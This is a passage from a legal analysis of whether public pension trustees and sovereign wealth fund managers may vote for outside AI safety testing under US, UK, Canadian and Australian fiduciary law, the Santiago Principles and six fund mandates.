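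A June 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, offers some legal support for treating AI safety as a financial factor. In it, the lawyers Keith Johnson, Susan Gary and Maurits Dolmans write that prudence requires trustees to investigate facts relevant to the fund's success and to adapt as knowledge changes. The long-term risks they cite from the World Economic Forum's 2026 list include "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The listing is decent evidence that the risk is foreseeable, but it doesn't help investors estimate what the risk could cost a particular company.

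The usual reply is that prudence concerns how trustees decide with the information they have at the time, not what they decide. A board could commission a staff analysis of the testing proposal, conclude that the delay would cost more than the accidents it prevented, and vote no. It would have acted prudently even if one of the developer's models caused a disaster the next year. A board that never considered the question would have a weaker defence.

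Calvello's argument supports a duty to ask about AI safety, which is much weaker than a duty to act. Even the duty to ask depends on the risk being material, which he doesn't fully establish. He says that AI safety risk is now "demonstrably" both foreseeable and material, but he sets aside whether the July failures caused lasting harm, which is most of what would make them material to a shareholder. His case is strongest for a fund with a large stake in a developer, where asking a few questions costs almost nothing compared with the money at risk. For a small fund that holds a very small stake through an index, relying on an outside manager's research is probably enough.

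### State laws on pecuniary factors

Some states have written the distinction between financial and other reasons into statute. Under the Florida Statutes' *Investments; exercising shareholder rights* (2024), public pension boards may consider only pecuniary factors when they invest and when they vote their shares. A pecuniary factor is one that the board "prudently determines" will probably have "a material effect on the risk or returns of an investment" over a time horizon that suits the plan's investment objectives and funding policy. The definition excludes furthering social, political or ideological interests.

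The definition leaves more room for safety than its reputation might suggest. The board decides what is material, as long as it does so prudently. It can also look many years ahead, which matters when testing delays sales next quarter but prevents an accident that might have happened in ten years. However, the words "of an investment" do not clearly cover a vote that would cost the developer money but protect the fund's other holdings.

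Florida can also enforce the rule itself, whether or not members have standing to sue. A state department reports violations to the attorney general, who can sue to stop them and recover legal fees if the suit succeeds. The Florida Statutes exempt individual accounts in which members choose their own investments.

Texas took a different approach in 2021. Senate Bill 13 required the state's large pension and school funds to sell their holdings in financial companies that the state comptroller listed as boycotting the energy industry, unless a fund found that selling would conflict with its fiduciary duty. The law restricts which shares a fund may own, but it does not define "pecuniary factor" or limit what a fund may consider when it votes its shares in an AI company.

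The retired state employee who challenged Oklahoma's similar blacklist has since won. In April 2026 the state's Supreme Court struck the law down in *Keenan v. Russ* because it conflicted with the fiduciary standards in Oklahoma's constitution. Johnson and his co-authors think the ruling could affect laws in about two-thirds of the states, including lists that serve liberal causes. That seems optimistic, since each case will depend on the wording of the state's constitution, and West Virginia's highest court has upheld a law directing how pension money was invested. But a state law that banned pension funds from investing in a dangerous AI developer could face the same objection.

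### The dispute over attorneys general's advice

State attorneys general have given funds and their managers conflicting advice about ESG factors. In 2022, the attorneys general of Louisiana and Indiana issued guidance concluding that investment firms that consider these factors would probably breach their duty to investors unless they fully disclosed what they were doing (National Law Review, *Louisiana and Indiana Attorneys-General Issue Guidance That Investment Firms Incorporating ESG Factors*, 2022).

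Johnson, Gary and Dolmans criticise attorneys general on both sides of the argument. They say the attorneys general's official advice treats a pension board as if it were an investment manager, who may run only part of the fund and work to a shorter horizon, and that it omits the duty to investigate and the duty of impartiality, which requires trustees to balance the interests of different groups of members. A fund that maximises this year's return at the expense of the next few decades may be unfair to its youngest members. This is a reason to take slow or rare harms from AI seriously, as long as they would eventually cost the fund money.

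The three lawyers want attorneys general to issue new opinions and suggest that legal ethics may require it. However, they also have a position to promote. Much of their post recommends managing risks across the whole economy, which is the subject of a handbook they cite as a basis for the post. A duty to investigate a risk does not by itself establish that any particular way of managing it is right.

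Both sides of the debate over environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing agree that trustees may weigh material risks for financial ends. In *Spence v. American Airlines*, a federal judge in Texas ruled in January 2025 that the airline had been disloyal to the members of its workplace retirement plan. It had let BlackRock, an outside manager, pursue ESG aims with the plan's money, including through shareholder votes. The judge did not find the airline imprudent, because it monitored its managers much as other large companies do, and he later awarded no damages. Opponents of ESG often cite the ruling, but the judge also wrote that weighing material risks and returns for financial ends is "no different than the standard investing process". On that reasoning, a trustee who votes for safety testing to protect the value of the shares is following ordinary investment practice.

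### The federal rules and the tie-breaker

The Labor Department has changed its rules for private pension plans with each change of president. In November 2020, under Donald Trump, it required plan managers to focus on financial factors. Under a second rule that December, managers did not have to cast every shareholder vote, but any vote they cast had to serve the plan's economic interests and not promote unrelated goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights*.

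Joe Biden's administration declined to enforce the investment rule. The Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2021) set out the administration's own plan. The final rule, issued in November 2022, confirmed that managers could weigh the economic effects of climate change and other ESG factors. Twenty-five states sued, and Congress voted to repeal the rule in 2023, but Biden vetoed the measure.

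The second Trump administration announced its replacement on 23 November 2026. Almazora reports that plan managers would have to act solely in members' interest, and only to provide their retirement income and financial benefits. The Department would expressly apply this standard to shareholder votes and talks with companies. It would also delete the references to ESG and remove a provision that lets employers consider workers' wishes when choosing which funds to offer.

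| | 2020 rules | 2022 rule | November 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for decisions | Financial factors | Risk and return, with express recognition of ESG factors | Members' financial benefits, with no mention of ESG |
| Tie-breaker | Only if financial factors could not separate the options, with written reasons | If the options serve the plan's financial interests equally well | None |
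| Shareholder votes | Economic interests only, with no duty to cast every vote | Members' financial interests come first | Express loyalty standard for votes and talks |

The tie-breaker lets a plan manager choose between two financially equal options on other grounds. For example, if two funds offer the same expected return for the same risk, the manager may pick the one that does more good. The 2026 proposal would remove the tie-breaker, so it is stricter than the first Trump administration's rule, which kept a narrow version.

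The Department argues that managers could use the tie-breaker to disguise personal preferences, according to AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026), an automated summary of the proposal. The worry has some merit, because forecasts are so rough that a motivated manager can find a tie almost anywhere. In the test case, staff might estimate that testing would leave the fund somewhere between $15 million worse off and $15 million better off. One trustee could call that a tie, while another could say the fund knows too little to tell. But when two options really are equal, the manager still has to choose, and members gain nothing if the choice is random. The Department also framed the tie-breaker around the choice of investments, so applying it to a shareholder vote requires a broader reading.

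The proposal is not an outright ban on ESG funds, as International Business Times' *Trump Moves To Rewrite 401(k) Investment Rules. ESG Considerations Face New Restrictions* (2026) points out. Even As You Sow, which opposes the proposal, reports that the Department concedes this. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, therefore goes too far in describing it as a ban on considering ESG factors. As You Sow objects that the proposal would frighten managers away from legitimate financial factors. It cites the Department's own estimate that more than $15 billion would leave ESG-related investments, about half of what the plans hold in them. This fear is easier to understand given that a Department official told reporters managers would "very rarely" find an ESG fund appropriate.

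None of these federal rules binds a state pension plan. ERISA's fiduciary standards apply to private-sector plans, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment* (2026) explains. Even for those plans, the November proposal is not yet law, and comments are open until 25 January 2027. A state attorney general's opinion carries weight with a public board, but a court can usually disagree with it.

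Federal rules can still affect state plans indirectly, both through state judges who look to ERISA and through outside managers, many of whom vote shares for public and private clients alike. The Department of Labor has reaffirmed that voting rights are plan assets, subject to the duties of prudence and loyalty, according to Morgan Lewis' *Proxy Voting Under ERISA* (2026). If a manager uses one voting policy for all its clients, tightening it to satisfy the Department may also change how the manager votes for a California or Florida pension fund.

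### Which written reasons would survive

The table gives the likely result if the board in the test case votes for outside testing and records its reason in the minutes. It covers Florida's statute and, for comparison, the two most recent federal standards as if they applied to the fund.

| Reason in the minutes | Florida's statute | 2022 federal rule | 2026 federal proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
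| Testing should save the developer more than it costs | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Testing should save the developer money, and it will also save lives | Doubtful | Probably survives | Doubtful |
| The financial effects are equal, so saving lives decides the vote | Fails | May survive as a tie-breaker | Fails |
| Testing will save lives, whatever it costs the fund | Fails | Fails | Fails |

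The mixed reason is doubtful in Florida because the board may consider only pecuniary factors, and the minutes would show that it considered something else. The November proposal has a similar effect. According to AiSeek, the Department would exclude factors unrelated to members' financial interests at every stage of choosing an investment, and a strict reader would apply the same rule to votes. A board could fix the problem by deleting the nonfinancial part of the reason.

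Staff can still discuss injuries and deaths in their analysis, because these lead to lawsuits, bans and lost customers. But they have to count these harms only as causes of financial loss and give no extra weight to their moral importance. A petition from members who want safer AI would not justify the vote either. The 2022 provision on workers' wishes covers only the choice of funds in plans where workers pick their own investments.

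A defensible record would include how an accident could cost the developer money, estimates of that loss and of the cost of delay, and how uncertain both estimates are. It would also explain the time horizon and why outside testers might catch faults that the developer's staff would miss. The trustees' public statements need to match the record. If the minutes cite litigation risk but the board's president tells a newspaper that the vote was about saving humanity, an attorney general who wants to challenge the vote will cite the president's statement first.

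## When non-financial reasons are allowed

British pension trustees can sometimes base a vote on a moral reason and record that reason in the minutes. They need good reason to think that the fund's members share the concern, and the decision must not risk a significant loss to the fund. The rule grew out of a dispute over coal in the 1980s. It now applies to local government pension funds, which form the only large public service scheme in Britain that holds investments.

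### The mineworkers' pension scheme

In April 1984, an English court decided *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, a dispute among the trustees of a mineworkers' pension scheme. The five trustees appointed by the National Union of Mineworkers had refused to approve an investment plan unless it banned investment in overseas companies and in oil and gas. Arthur Scargill, the leading union trustee, argued their case in person. According to the Law Commission's *Background Material on the Law of Pension Investment* (2016), he said that such investments went against union policy and would hurt the scheme's beneficiaries by damaging the coal industry. He also claimed that he could object to them even if the fund lost money as a result.

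The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against the union's trustees. He held that trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, and that when a trust exists to provide money, these are "normally their best financial interests". Many of the beneficiaries were retired miners, or the widows and children of miners who had died, and their interests were not the same as the industry's. Megarry found the connection between the two sets of interests "too remote and insubstantial". He also held that trustees must put aside their personal views.

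Megarry allowed an exception for cases such as a trust whose beneficiaries are all adults with strict moral views, who condemn alcohol, tobacco, popular entertainment and armaments. They might prefer a smaller return to a larger one from "evil and tainted sources", and the smaller return could then be for their benefit. Megarry thought such cases would be very rare, and trustees who relied on the exception would carry a heavy burden of proof. A public fund with tens of thousands of members will never meet those conditions on AI, and will rarely meet them on other issues.

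Lawyers still disagree about how much weight Cowan v Scargill deserves. In a 2005 report for a United Nations finance programme, the law firm Freshfields called the case unreliable because Scargill had represented himself and nobody had argued the points properly. Megarry, the judge, later described it in a lecture as "a dull case" that did not require trustees to maximise profit regardless of other considerations.

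Two later rulings suggest more flexibility. Edinburgh's council had sold its trust funds' South African investments under its policy of being "an apartheid-free authority". A Scottish court found that the council had breached its duty, but only by applying the policy without taking professional advice or asking whether the sale was in the beneficiaries' best interests. In the other case, the Bishop of Oxford and other clergy challenged the Church of England's investment managers for giving too much weight to money. The managers already excluded about 13% of the British stock market by value, including alcohol, tobacco and arms companies, and the clergy's policy would have excluded about 37%. The judge sided with the managers, reasoning that Christians disagreed about what their ethics required and that the managers were right not to favour one view if doing so risked "significant financial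 detriment".

### The Law Commission's two conditions

In 2013 the government asked the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, how far pension trustees could look beyond financial return. The Commission answered in 2014 that it depends on the trustees' motive. Selling tobacco shares for fear of lawsuits counts as financial, but selling them because tobacco kills people does not. *Road to 2030* (Sayer and Gilmour, 2026) explains that the Financial Markets Law Committee, a group of legal experts, said more bluntly in 2024 that the reason for considering a factor makes it financial, whatever the subject.

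The Commission concluded that trustees should consider financially material risks, though they decide which risks are material and what to do about them. They may also act on a non-financial factor, but they must have good reason to think that members share the concern, and the decision should not involve "a risk of significant financial detriment to the fund". This test allows a small loss, unlike the American tie-breaker, which applied only when two options were financially equal.

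Trustees may have enough support if most members oppose an investment and the rest are neutral. But if a minority strongly disagrees and the issue is clearly controversial, the Commission expects courts to want trustees to consider only financial factors. Trustees can accept some possible loss, as long as it is not significant, if they have compelling evidence that members feel strongly. Weak support may be enough only if advisers expect no loss. Trustees can go further if the trust deed expressly permits it or if a member with an individual account has chosen a particular fund. They can also be more flexible where members share a moral outlook, as in a religious group's pension scheme.

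All of this is optional for trustees. They may ask their members what they think about AI but have no duty to, and members cannot use the test to force a vote for safety.

The IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, has told the Law Commission that the test does not seem workable. Law Commission staff would presumably reply that the test only describes existing law, since the 2014 report made few proposals for changing legislation. UKSA, which represents private shareholders, would allow non-financial goals if they help the fund financially, are "demonstrably neutral" or demonstrably match beneficiaries' views (UKSA 2026). This requires firmer proof than the Commission's "good reason to think", but it is looser in one way, because either neutrality or beneficiaries' agreement would be enough, while the Commission requires both agreement and a limit on losses.

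### Local government funds

Local authorities in England and Wales run 89 pension funds for their employees, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW. These funds are based on statute rather than a trust, so their administrators are not strictly trustees. In 2016 the government issued guidance that let administrators weigh non-financial concerns under the same two conditions. It added that they should not use pension policies to boycott foreign nations or British defence industries, or pursue policies contrary to British foreign or defence policy. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign challenged these restrictions in court.

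The UK Supreme Court struck them down by three votes to two in *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)* (2020). According to the press summary, Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, called the two conditions uncontroversial. He reasoned that Parliament had let the minister say how administrators should approach non-financial concerns, but not which investments they should avoid. He saw the administrators as "quasi-trustees" who should act in members' best interests, and the money as the employees' own, not the public's. Lady Arden and Lord Sales dissented. They thought people might identify the funds with the British state, which gave ministers a legitimate interest in what the funds boycotted.

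Parliament reversed part of the result in 2022 by allowing ministers to give guidance or directions on investments that conflict with foreign and defence policy. This power could affect a fund that avoids an AI developer because of its military contracts. It does not obviously cover a vote for safety testing, and on Lord Wilson's reasoning a minister would need clear authority from Parliament to forbid such a vote.

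Lord Wilson's point about ownership is legally correct, but it overlooks that taxpayers, as with American public pensions, may pay for much of a safety measure that members support. The test does not require anyone to consult those taxpayers.

Councils also need to avoid Edinburgh's mistake of simply applying council policy to the pension fund. If a council passed a motion in favour of AI safety, its pension committee would still need to consider the members' interests and take financial advice itself before acting on the motion.

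### The guidance of November 2026

Over the past year ministers have tried to clarify how trustees should treat risks to the whole economy and to members' standard of living. In December 2025 the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, promised statutory guidance for private pension schemes set up as trusts, as IPE reported. The promise followed an amendment by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, who wanted trustees to be able to weigh system-wide concerns, members' views and the foreseeable effects of the companies they own.

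On 23 March 2026, the House of Lords voted 225 to 202 against the clause that would have given the guidance statutory force. Burges Salmon's *A Step Back?* (2026) explains that trustees would have had to consider the guidance and be able to show that they had, but could have departed from it for good reason. Opponents feared that governments would gradually redefine members' best interests to suit their own politics. According to LCP's *Pensions Bulletin 2026/28* (2026), the government went ahead with non-statutory guidance and opened a consultation on a draft in early November.

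Conway's *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* describes draft guidance under which a financially material risk can come from one company, the portfolio, the economy or the wider system. Under the draft, trustees should feel confident about weighing such a risk even if they cannot quantify it. They may also consider members' future living costs and the real value of their pensions, where there is a credible financial connection. The draft suggests that pension schemes work together on risks that no single scheme can manage. It also lists "technological developments" among the things that could be material. UKSIF, a sustainable investment group, had asked for trustee guidance to name AI directly. The draft's wording is vaguer and could just as well mean an investment opportunity.

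The standard-of-living point resembles a legal interpretation that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland and the pension provider NatWest Cushon issued in March 2025. *Legal interpretation argues trustees can take broader view of fiduciary duty* (Stapleton) reports their view that trustees can reasonably consider how well members will live in retirement. If an AI accident disrupted power supplies and doubled fuel prices, a pensioner's income would buy less even if the fund was unharmed. A trustee could call that a financial concern and avoid the two conditions. The argument's weak point is that one fund's vote has to make some difference to the accident, and the accident has to affect prices.

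Solicitors Journal's *Clarifying fiduciary duties in pension investments* distinguishes between the harm that system-wide risks do to a fund and the fund's contribution to those risks. Narrow readings of fiduciary duty give trustees little basis for reducing that contribution, because their fund may get little of the benefit. A vote for outside testing is mostly an attempt to reduce that contribution.

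The draft changes little in law. Bell told Parliament on 23 November that it creates no new duties, protections or liabilities, according to UK Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2026), so it would not protect trustees if someone sued them. The final version is due in early 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Pensions Essentials* (2026). It is for private trust-based schemes, so it does not directly cover the local government funds. Their administrators may well consult it anyway, since their duties closely resemble those of trustees.

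### Canada's duty to seek the maximum return

By statute, CPP Investments must act in the best interests of contributors to and beneficiaries of Canada's national pension plan, and seek the maximum rate of return without undue risk of loss. That wording has no equivalent of the British permission to act on a shared moral concern, and even a small deliberate loss is hard to reconcile with seeking a "maximum" return. The words "undue risk of loss" are more useful to someone worried about AI, because they allow the fund to accept a lower return to avoid a danger.

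Four young Canadians are relying on those words in a lawsuit about climate change. Aliya Hirji, Travis Olson, Ravneet Singh and Chloe Tse sued CPP Investments in the Ontario Superior Court in October 2025. Their lawyers say the fund's climate modelling drastically underestimates the financial risk, according to Goldblatt Partners' *Canada's largest pension investment manager sued over alleged climate risk mismanagement* (2025). BNN Bloomberg's *CPP Investments accused of failing to properly factor climate risk* (2025) reported that one of the four wanted to retire "on a stable pension into a livable future", but the legal claim concerns only the pension.

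The claimants also accuse the fund of treating generations unequally. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canadian pension fund sued over alleged climate risk management* calls the case the first in the world to focus on the duty of impartiality between generations. A 20-year-old contributor has decades longer than a pensioner to suffer from a slow-building risk. The same argument could apply to AI, but less strongly, because many people who fear an AI disaster expect it soon enough to harm pensioners too.

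The Climate Litigation Database still listed the case as pending in July 2026. The plan pays benefits by formula, so the claimants may face the same standing problem that defeated the New York City employees. If they get past it, a Canadian who thought the fund was ignoring AI risk could follow their example and sue to make the fund examine and manage that risk, but would still need evidence that the risk threatened the fund's money.

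### Australia's best financial interests duty

Australia's Parliament settled one of the arguments over *Cowan* by requiring trustees of superannuation (workplace retirement) funds to act in members' "best financial interests" rather than their "best interests". The change took effect in July 2021. If a regulator seeks a penalty for a breach, the trustee must produce evidence that it met the duty. Some public employees' schemes are exempt, and the duty does not cover the Future Fund, Australia's sovereign wealth fund, which has its own statute.

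The added word "financial" leaves little room for Megarry's exception. Members with strict moral views might sincerely prefer less money, but less money is not in their financial interests. In the test case of the AI developer, an Australian trustee could vote for outside testing if they expected it to protect the fund's return, and would need to keep the analysis on file. A trustee who expected a $5 million loss could not use a survey of members to defend the vote.

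Pension Policy International's *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk* nevertheless describes Australia as "leading the way" in bringing sustainability into trustees' duties. That description is compatible with Australia's focus on financial interests if sustainability means financial risk. The article also stresses that British law refers to best interests, not financial interests, and treats the financial reading as one of several interpretations. Australia's amendment indirectly supports that argument, because Parliament would have had little reason to add "financial" if everyone had agreed that the word was already implied.

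### Asking members about AI

The British conditions matter most in the version of the test case where testing leaves the investor $5 million worse off. No British local government fund is anywhere near as large as that investor. A fund that held 0.01% of every company would have about $150 million in a developer worth $1.5 trillion and would lose $50,000.

A fund acting on a non-financial concern about AI safety would first need good reason to think that its members shared the concern. Trustees can sometimes assume this. The Law Commission gives the example of cluster bombs, which Britain has banned by treaty. That ban, together with a few letters from members who agreed and none from members who disagreed, would be enough. No treaty bans the release of an untested AI model, so trustees would probably have to ask their members.

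A fair question to members would name the safety measure and its cost, because almost everyone would say yes to "Do you want AI to be safe?" and the answer would be useless. For example, a fund with 50,000 members could ask whether they supported outside tests before each release if the delay cost the fund about a dollar per member. The question should also mention what members might lose besides money, such as earlier access to a model that helps doctors. National opinion polls would help a little, but council employees may not think like the general public, and concern about AI in general could mean concern about jobs.

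Low turnout would be a problem, because if 10% of members reply and most of them favour testing, the trustees still know little about the other 90%. The Commission's approach arguably lets trustees treat silence as neutrality, but members who ignore a pension survey have not expressed a view. If some members object strongly, perhaps because they believe that delaying AI would also lead to deaths, it would be safer for trustees to rely on a purely financial case. Outside testing is at least easier to agree on than selling the fund's shares in every AI company.

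### How large a loss is significant

The Law Commission gives no figure for a "significant" loss. Its main illustration, the Church of England case, concerned the share of the market that a fund excluded. The 13% and 37% figures therefore have little bearing on shareholder votes, which don't exclude any investments. They are more relevant to exclusion, since technology now makes up about half of the S&P 500. A fund that refused to own any technology stocks would exclude a much larger share of the market than the clergy proposed, but dropping one AI developer would usually leave a fund well diversified.

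The loss in the test case is tiny relative to the fund. Fifty thousand dollars is about 0.03% of a $150 million stake, and the stake is only part of the fund. The expected loss is even smaller because the vote would rarely decide the outcome. A judge therefore seems very unlikely to consider the loss significant.

The Law Commission asks whether there is a risk of *significant detriment*, but the Supreme Court's press summary describes the test in the government's guidance as whether there is a *significant risk* of detriment. A near-certain loss of $50,000 passes the Commission's version because the loss is small. Read literally, the other version would rule it out because the loss is so likely. A small chance of losing a tenth of the fund would fail the Commission's version and pass the other. The judges called the tests uncontroversial and probably did not mean to change them, so the Commission's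 version seems the better guide. Still, a careful fund would take advice on both the size of the loss and its probability.

### Whether survival is a moral concern

The two conditions fit moral disapproval well, but they are hard to apply to a member who wants AI tested so that it does not kill her. Her wish is not obviously an ethical opinion, and it is very different from disapproving of tobacco.

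One argument is that members' survival is part of their best interests. Megarry said that "benefit" had a very wide meaning and that best interests were only "normally" financial, and members must be alive to use their pensions. The condition about shared concerns exists to stop trustees from imposing their ethics on members, and assuming that members want to live does not do that. On this view, trustees do not need to survey members. Members may disagree about whether AI could kill them and whether outside testing would help, but those are questions of fact, on which the trustees should take expert advice.

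However, trustees hold the power to invest in order to pay pensions. The miners also cared about their jobs and communities, but the court still refused to let their pension fund serve the coal industry. If trustees could spend money on whatever kept members alive, they could pay for ambulances and safer roads, which would save lives more reliably than a shareholder vote at an AI company. The Law Commission also gives "improving members' quality of life" as an example of a non-financial concern, so it would be odd to call keeping them alive a financial one.

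The case against is stronger as a reading of current law, though it has a strange result under the draft guidance: trustees could treat an AI accident's effect on a pensioner's heating bill as a financial matter, but not its harm to the pensioner. The classification makes little difference when a safety measure is cheap, because members' wish to live is easy to establish and a $50,000 loss is within the limit. It matters when the measure would cost the fund a large part of its value. If survival is a non-financial concern, trustees should normally not accept a significant loss, however many members support it. If survival is part of members' best interests, trustees could accept a larger loss, but they would have to meet Megarry's heavy burden of proof with evidence about an event that has never happened.

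## What sovereign wealth fund mandates permit

The state that owns a sovereign wealth fund also writes its mandate and supervises its managers, so it can decide whether to give up some return to protect people from dangerous AI. Managers who want to make that trade-off have to wait for the state's decision, unless their mandate already permits it.

### Why trust law rarely applies

Norway's fund is legally a bank deposit. Under an earlier text of the mandate, issued by the Norwegian government (2017), the finance ministry places kroner in an account at Norges Bank, the country's central bank, which invests the money in its own name. The account's value rises and falls with the investments. The arrangement is not a trust, and Norwegian citizens have no personal share of the fund to defend in court.

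Other states use different legal forms to much the same effect. Temasek is a company whose only shareholder is Singapore's finance ministry. New Zealand's fund belongs to the Crown, and a public body called the Guardians invests it. The limits on managers come from a statute, a minister's instruction or a company's own constitution. If managers exceed these limits, the state can tighten the instructions or replace the board. A court can sometimes review whether a public body obeyed its statute, but the state seldom needs a court to enforce the limits.

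Governments can change a sovereign wealth fund's mandate quickly. In November 2025, Norway's government replaced its fund's ethical guidelines three days after parliament asked for a review of them. By contrast, Californians would have to amend their constitution to change CalPERS's duty of loyalty. Because a government can change a mandate so quickly, one that favoured AI safety might not outlast the government that wrote it.

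In the test case, a fund's manager votes for outside testing to save lives, expecting the fund to lose $5 million. Under a return mandate, the manager has probably exceeded the instructions, but would likely only have to explain the vote to the ministry. For a fund the size of Norway's, the loss is about 0.0002% of its value.

### The Santiago Principles

The Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary guidelines that a working group of sovereign funds drafted in 2008, are the nearest thing to an international standard. Western governments wanted the funds' money but feared that foreign states would use their shareholdings for political ends. Principle 19, as set out in GIC's *Investment and risk management framework*, addresses that fear. A fund's investment decisions should aim to "maximize risk-adjusted financial returns" and rest on "economic and financial grounds". The fund should state any other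 influences clearly in its investment policy and disclose them to the public.

A fund could therefore pursue AI safety for its own sake and still comply, provided it announced the aim. It would not comply if it published a purely financial policy and then quietly voted on moral grounds, or if it quietly used its votes to win data centres for its own country. The second case is closer to what the host governments feared.

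Funds apply Principle 19 very differently. GIC's policy is to invest only for economic and financial reasons. Under that policy, it could press Anthropic, in which it has invested, for more testing only to protect its money. The Norwegian government's *GAPP Principle 19*, a self-assessment that predates the 2025 changes, reports the principle as implemented and lists the fund's ethical exclusions alongside its return objective.

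Under Principle 21, funds should use their ownership rights, including voting, consistently with their investment policy and in a way that protects the financial value of their investments. Because "investments" is plural, a fund could arguably cast a vote that would cost the developer money but protect the fund's other companies. It would be harder to justify a vote that costs the whole fund money, even if the fund has disclosed its moral aim.

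In *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, Das calls the Principles soft law with no legal enforcement mechanism and describes them as a bargain in which funds accept standards in return for access to foreign markets. Das advises the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) but was giving a personal view. According to IFSWF's *Santiago Principles*, the forum's full members publish assessments of their own compliance and are asked to revise them every three years. These self-assessments are weak evidence that funds follow the rules. But funds do have an incentive to look commercial, because host governments may block the next purchase by a fund they suspect of hidden aims.

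### Six mandates compared

The table gives the main aim of six state investors and what their managers could do for AI safety without new instructions. GPIF, Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, is a public pension reserve run under statute. MGX is a technology investor founded in 2024 by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, and the local AI group G42.

| Fund | Main aim | What managers could do for safety now |
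| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Highest possible return after costs, at acceptable risk | Vote and argue for tests that protect long-term return |
| New Zealand Superannuation Fund | Maximum return without undue risk, while protecting the country's reputation | The same, and act on a company whose conduct would embarrass the country |
| Japan's GPIF | Safe and efficient long-term investment, solely for the people insured | Ask outside managers to treat safety as a financial risk when they vote |
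| Australia's Future Fund | A target return above inflation, without excessive risk | Vote for tests that protect return |
| Temasek | Long-term value, under its own charter | Adopt a safety policy by decision of its board |
| Mubadala and MGX | Return, plus Abu Dhabi's economic and technological growth | Press for safety where it serves return or the emirate's plans |

Norges Bank can do more about AI safety than the phrase "highest possible return" suggests. Its principles for responsible investment (Norges Bank, 2015) tie the fund's long-term return to sustainable economic, environmental and social development and to "well-functioning, legitimate and efficient markets". The text, last amended in December 2025, would support a shareholder vote for model testing if the Bank expected an AI accident to damage the economy. The Bank also sends company boards documents stating its expectations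 on subjects such as climate and human rights, and it could cover model testing in one of these without asking the ministry. But it could not knowingly accept a loss to save lives, because responsible management has to stay within the financial objective.

New Zealand's statute requires the Guardians to maximise return without undue risk "to the Fund as a whole". That wording fits a vote that costs the developer money but protects the rest of the portfolio, while Florida's phrase "of an investment" does not clearly cover such a vote. The New Zealand statute also requires the Guardians to avoid prejudice to "New Zealand's reputation as a responsible member of the world community", which is the clearest non-financial duty in the table.

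However, the clause protects the country's reputation, not the people an AI model might hurt. No treaty requires outside testing, so a small shareholding in a developer that refuses it doesn't embarrass the country today. It might after a disaster, but by then the vote would be too late. The Guardians have had more success by talking to companies. After a gunman livestreamed the 2019 attacks on two Christchurch mosques, they led more than 100 investors in pressing Facebook, Alphabet and Twitter to control such footage better, which required no change to their mandate.

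Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) has less direct influence over votes. Japanese law bars it from picking shares itself, so outside managers hold the shares and vote them. GPIF could include AI safety in the standards it uses to judge those managers, but it would need a financial reason because it must invest solely for the insured. American rules that use the word "solely" impose a similar requirement.

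Australia's ministers set the Future Fund's return target and its limits on risk. Their instructions also refer to the government's reputation in financial markets, so a high-profile campaign against an AI company could count against the fund's board. In November 2024 the ministers told the board to consider national priorities, including housing and the energy transition but not AI safety, where this was consistent with its return target. The change shows that a government can add a policy aim to a commercial fund without passing a new law or changing the return target.

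Temasek has no statutory investment mandate. Its charter describes an investor that delivers value over the long term and acts as a steward for future generations, and the Singapore government says it does not direct individual investments. Temasek's directors could decide to invest only in AI developers that accept outside tests. They would still owe duties to Temasek under ordinary company law, so they would want to explain how the policy served the company's long-term value. Anthropic, in which Temasek holds shares, would be an obvious place to start applying it.

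Mubadala and MGX have strategic aims as part of their purpose, but those aims may conflict with safety. MGX exists to invest in AI and the chips and data centres behind it. A manager there could defend outside testing as a way to protect a large stake, or to keep foreign governments willing to share technology with Abu Dhabi. Delaying a model to protect strangers' lives would be harder to defend under that purpose. Mubadala also leads the IFSWF's current project on AI, but the forum's annual review describes that project as part of an inquiry into where the funds' capital is concentrated, which is a financial concern. Abu Dhabi's rulers could change either investor's approach very quickly, and outsiders might never learn of it.

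### The case for keeping policy out of the fund

In a 2026 white paper, the Norwegian government described its sovereign wealth fund as "not a policy tool" and limited the fund's purpose to long-term saving. Politicians are meant to pursue their other aims through the state budget. The fund pays for about a quarter of that budget, so lower returns would eventually leave less money for all of those aims, including any spending on AI safety.

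Spending through the budget also makes costs visible. Norway's fund could give up $5 million by voting for safety tests without parliament approving the sum, whereas a $5 million grant for safety research would appear in the budget, where politicians could compare it with spending the same amount on hospitals. The state can also directly regulate models that developers sell in Norway, through laws that apply to every company, not only those in which it owns shares.

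A single financial aim makes managers easier to judge. In 2025 Norges Bank's return was 0.28 percentage points below the benchmark, a shortfall of more than NOK 50 billion, and the ministry can ask what went wrong. If the Bank were also responsible for making AI safer, it could attribute part of a shortfall to its principles, and the ministry would struggle to tell how much was really due to poor stock-picking. This argument is stronger against selling shares than against voting them. A vote for testing usually costs the fund little and barely affects the comparison with the benchmark, since the index includes the same developer.

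Under the arm's-length rule, the ministry sets the mandate, but Norges Bank decides how to invest and vote. Ministers therefore do not have to answer for votes at thousands of companies, and the companies have less reason to treat a vote as a message from the Norwegian state. The white paper warns that foreigners may come to see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly.

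AI makes that warning more serious. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and accounts for slightly more than half of the Norwegian fund's benchmark. IFSWF found that the American share of all sovereign funds' disclosed direct investment rose from about 28% in 2021 to over 41% in 2025. American tax law exempts foreign governments from tax on much of their income from American shares, and Congress could withdraw that exemption. If a foreign state fund helped to delay an American model, people in Washington could easily see that as an attempt to slow the country in its competition with China.

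### Ownership as a lever abroad

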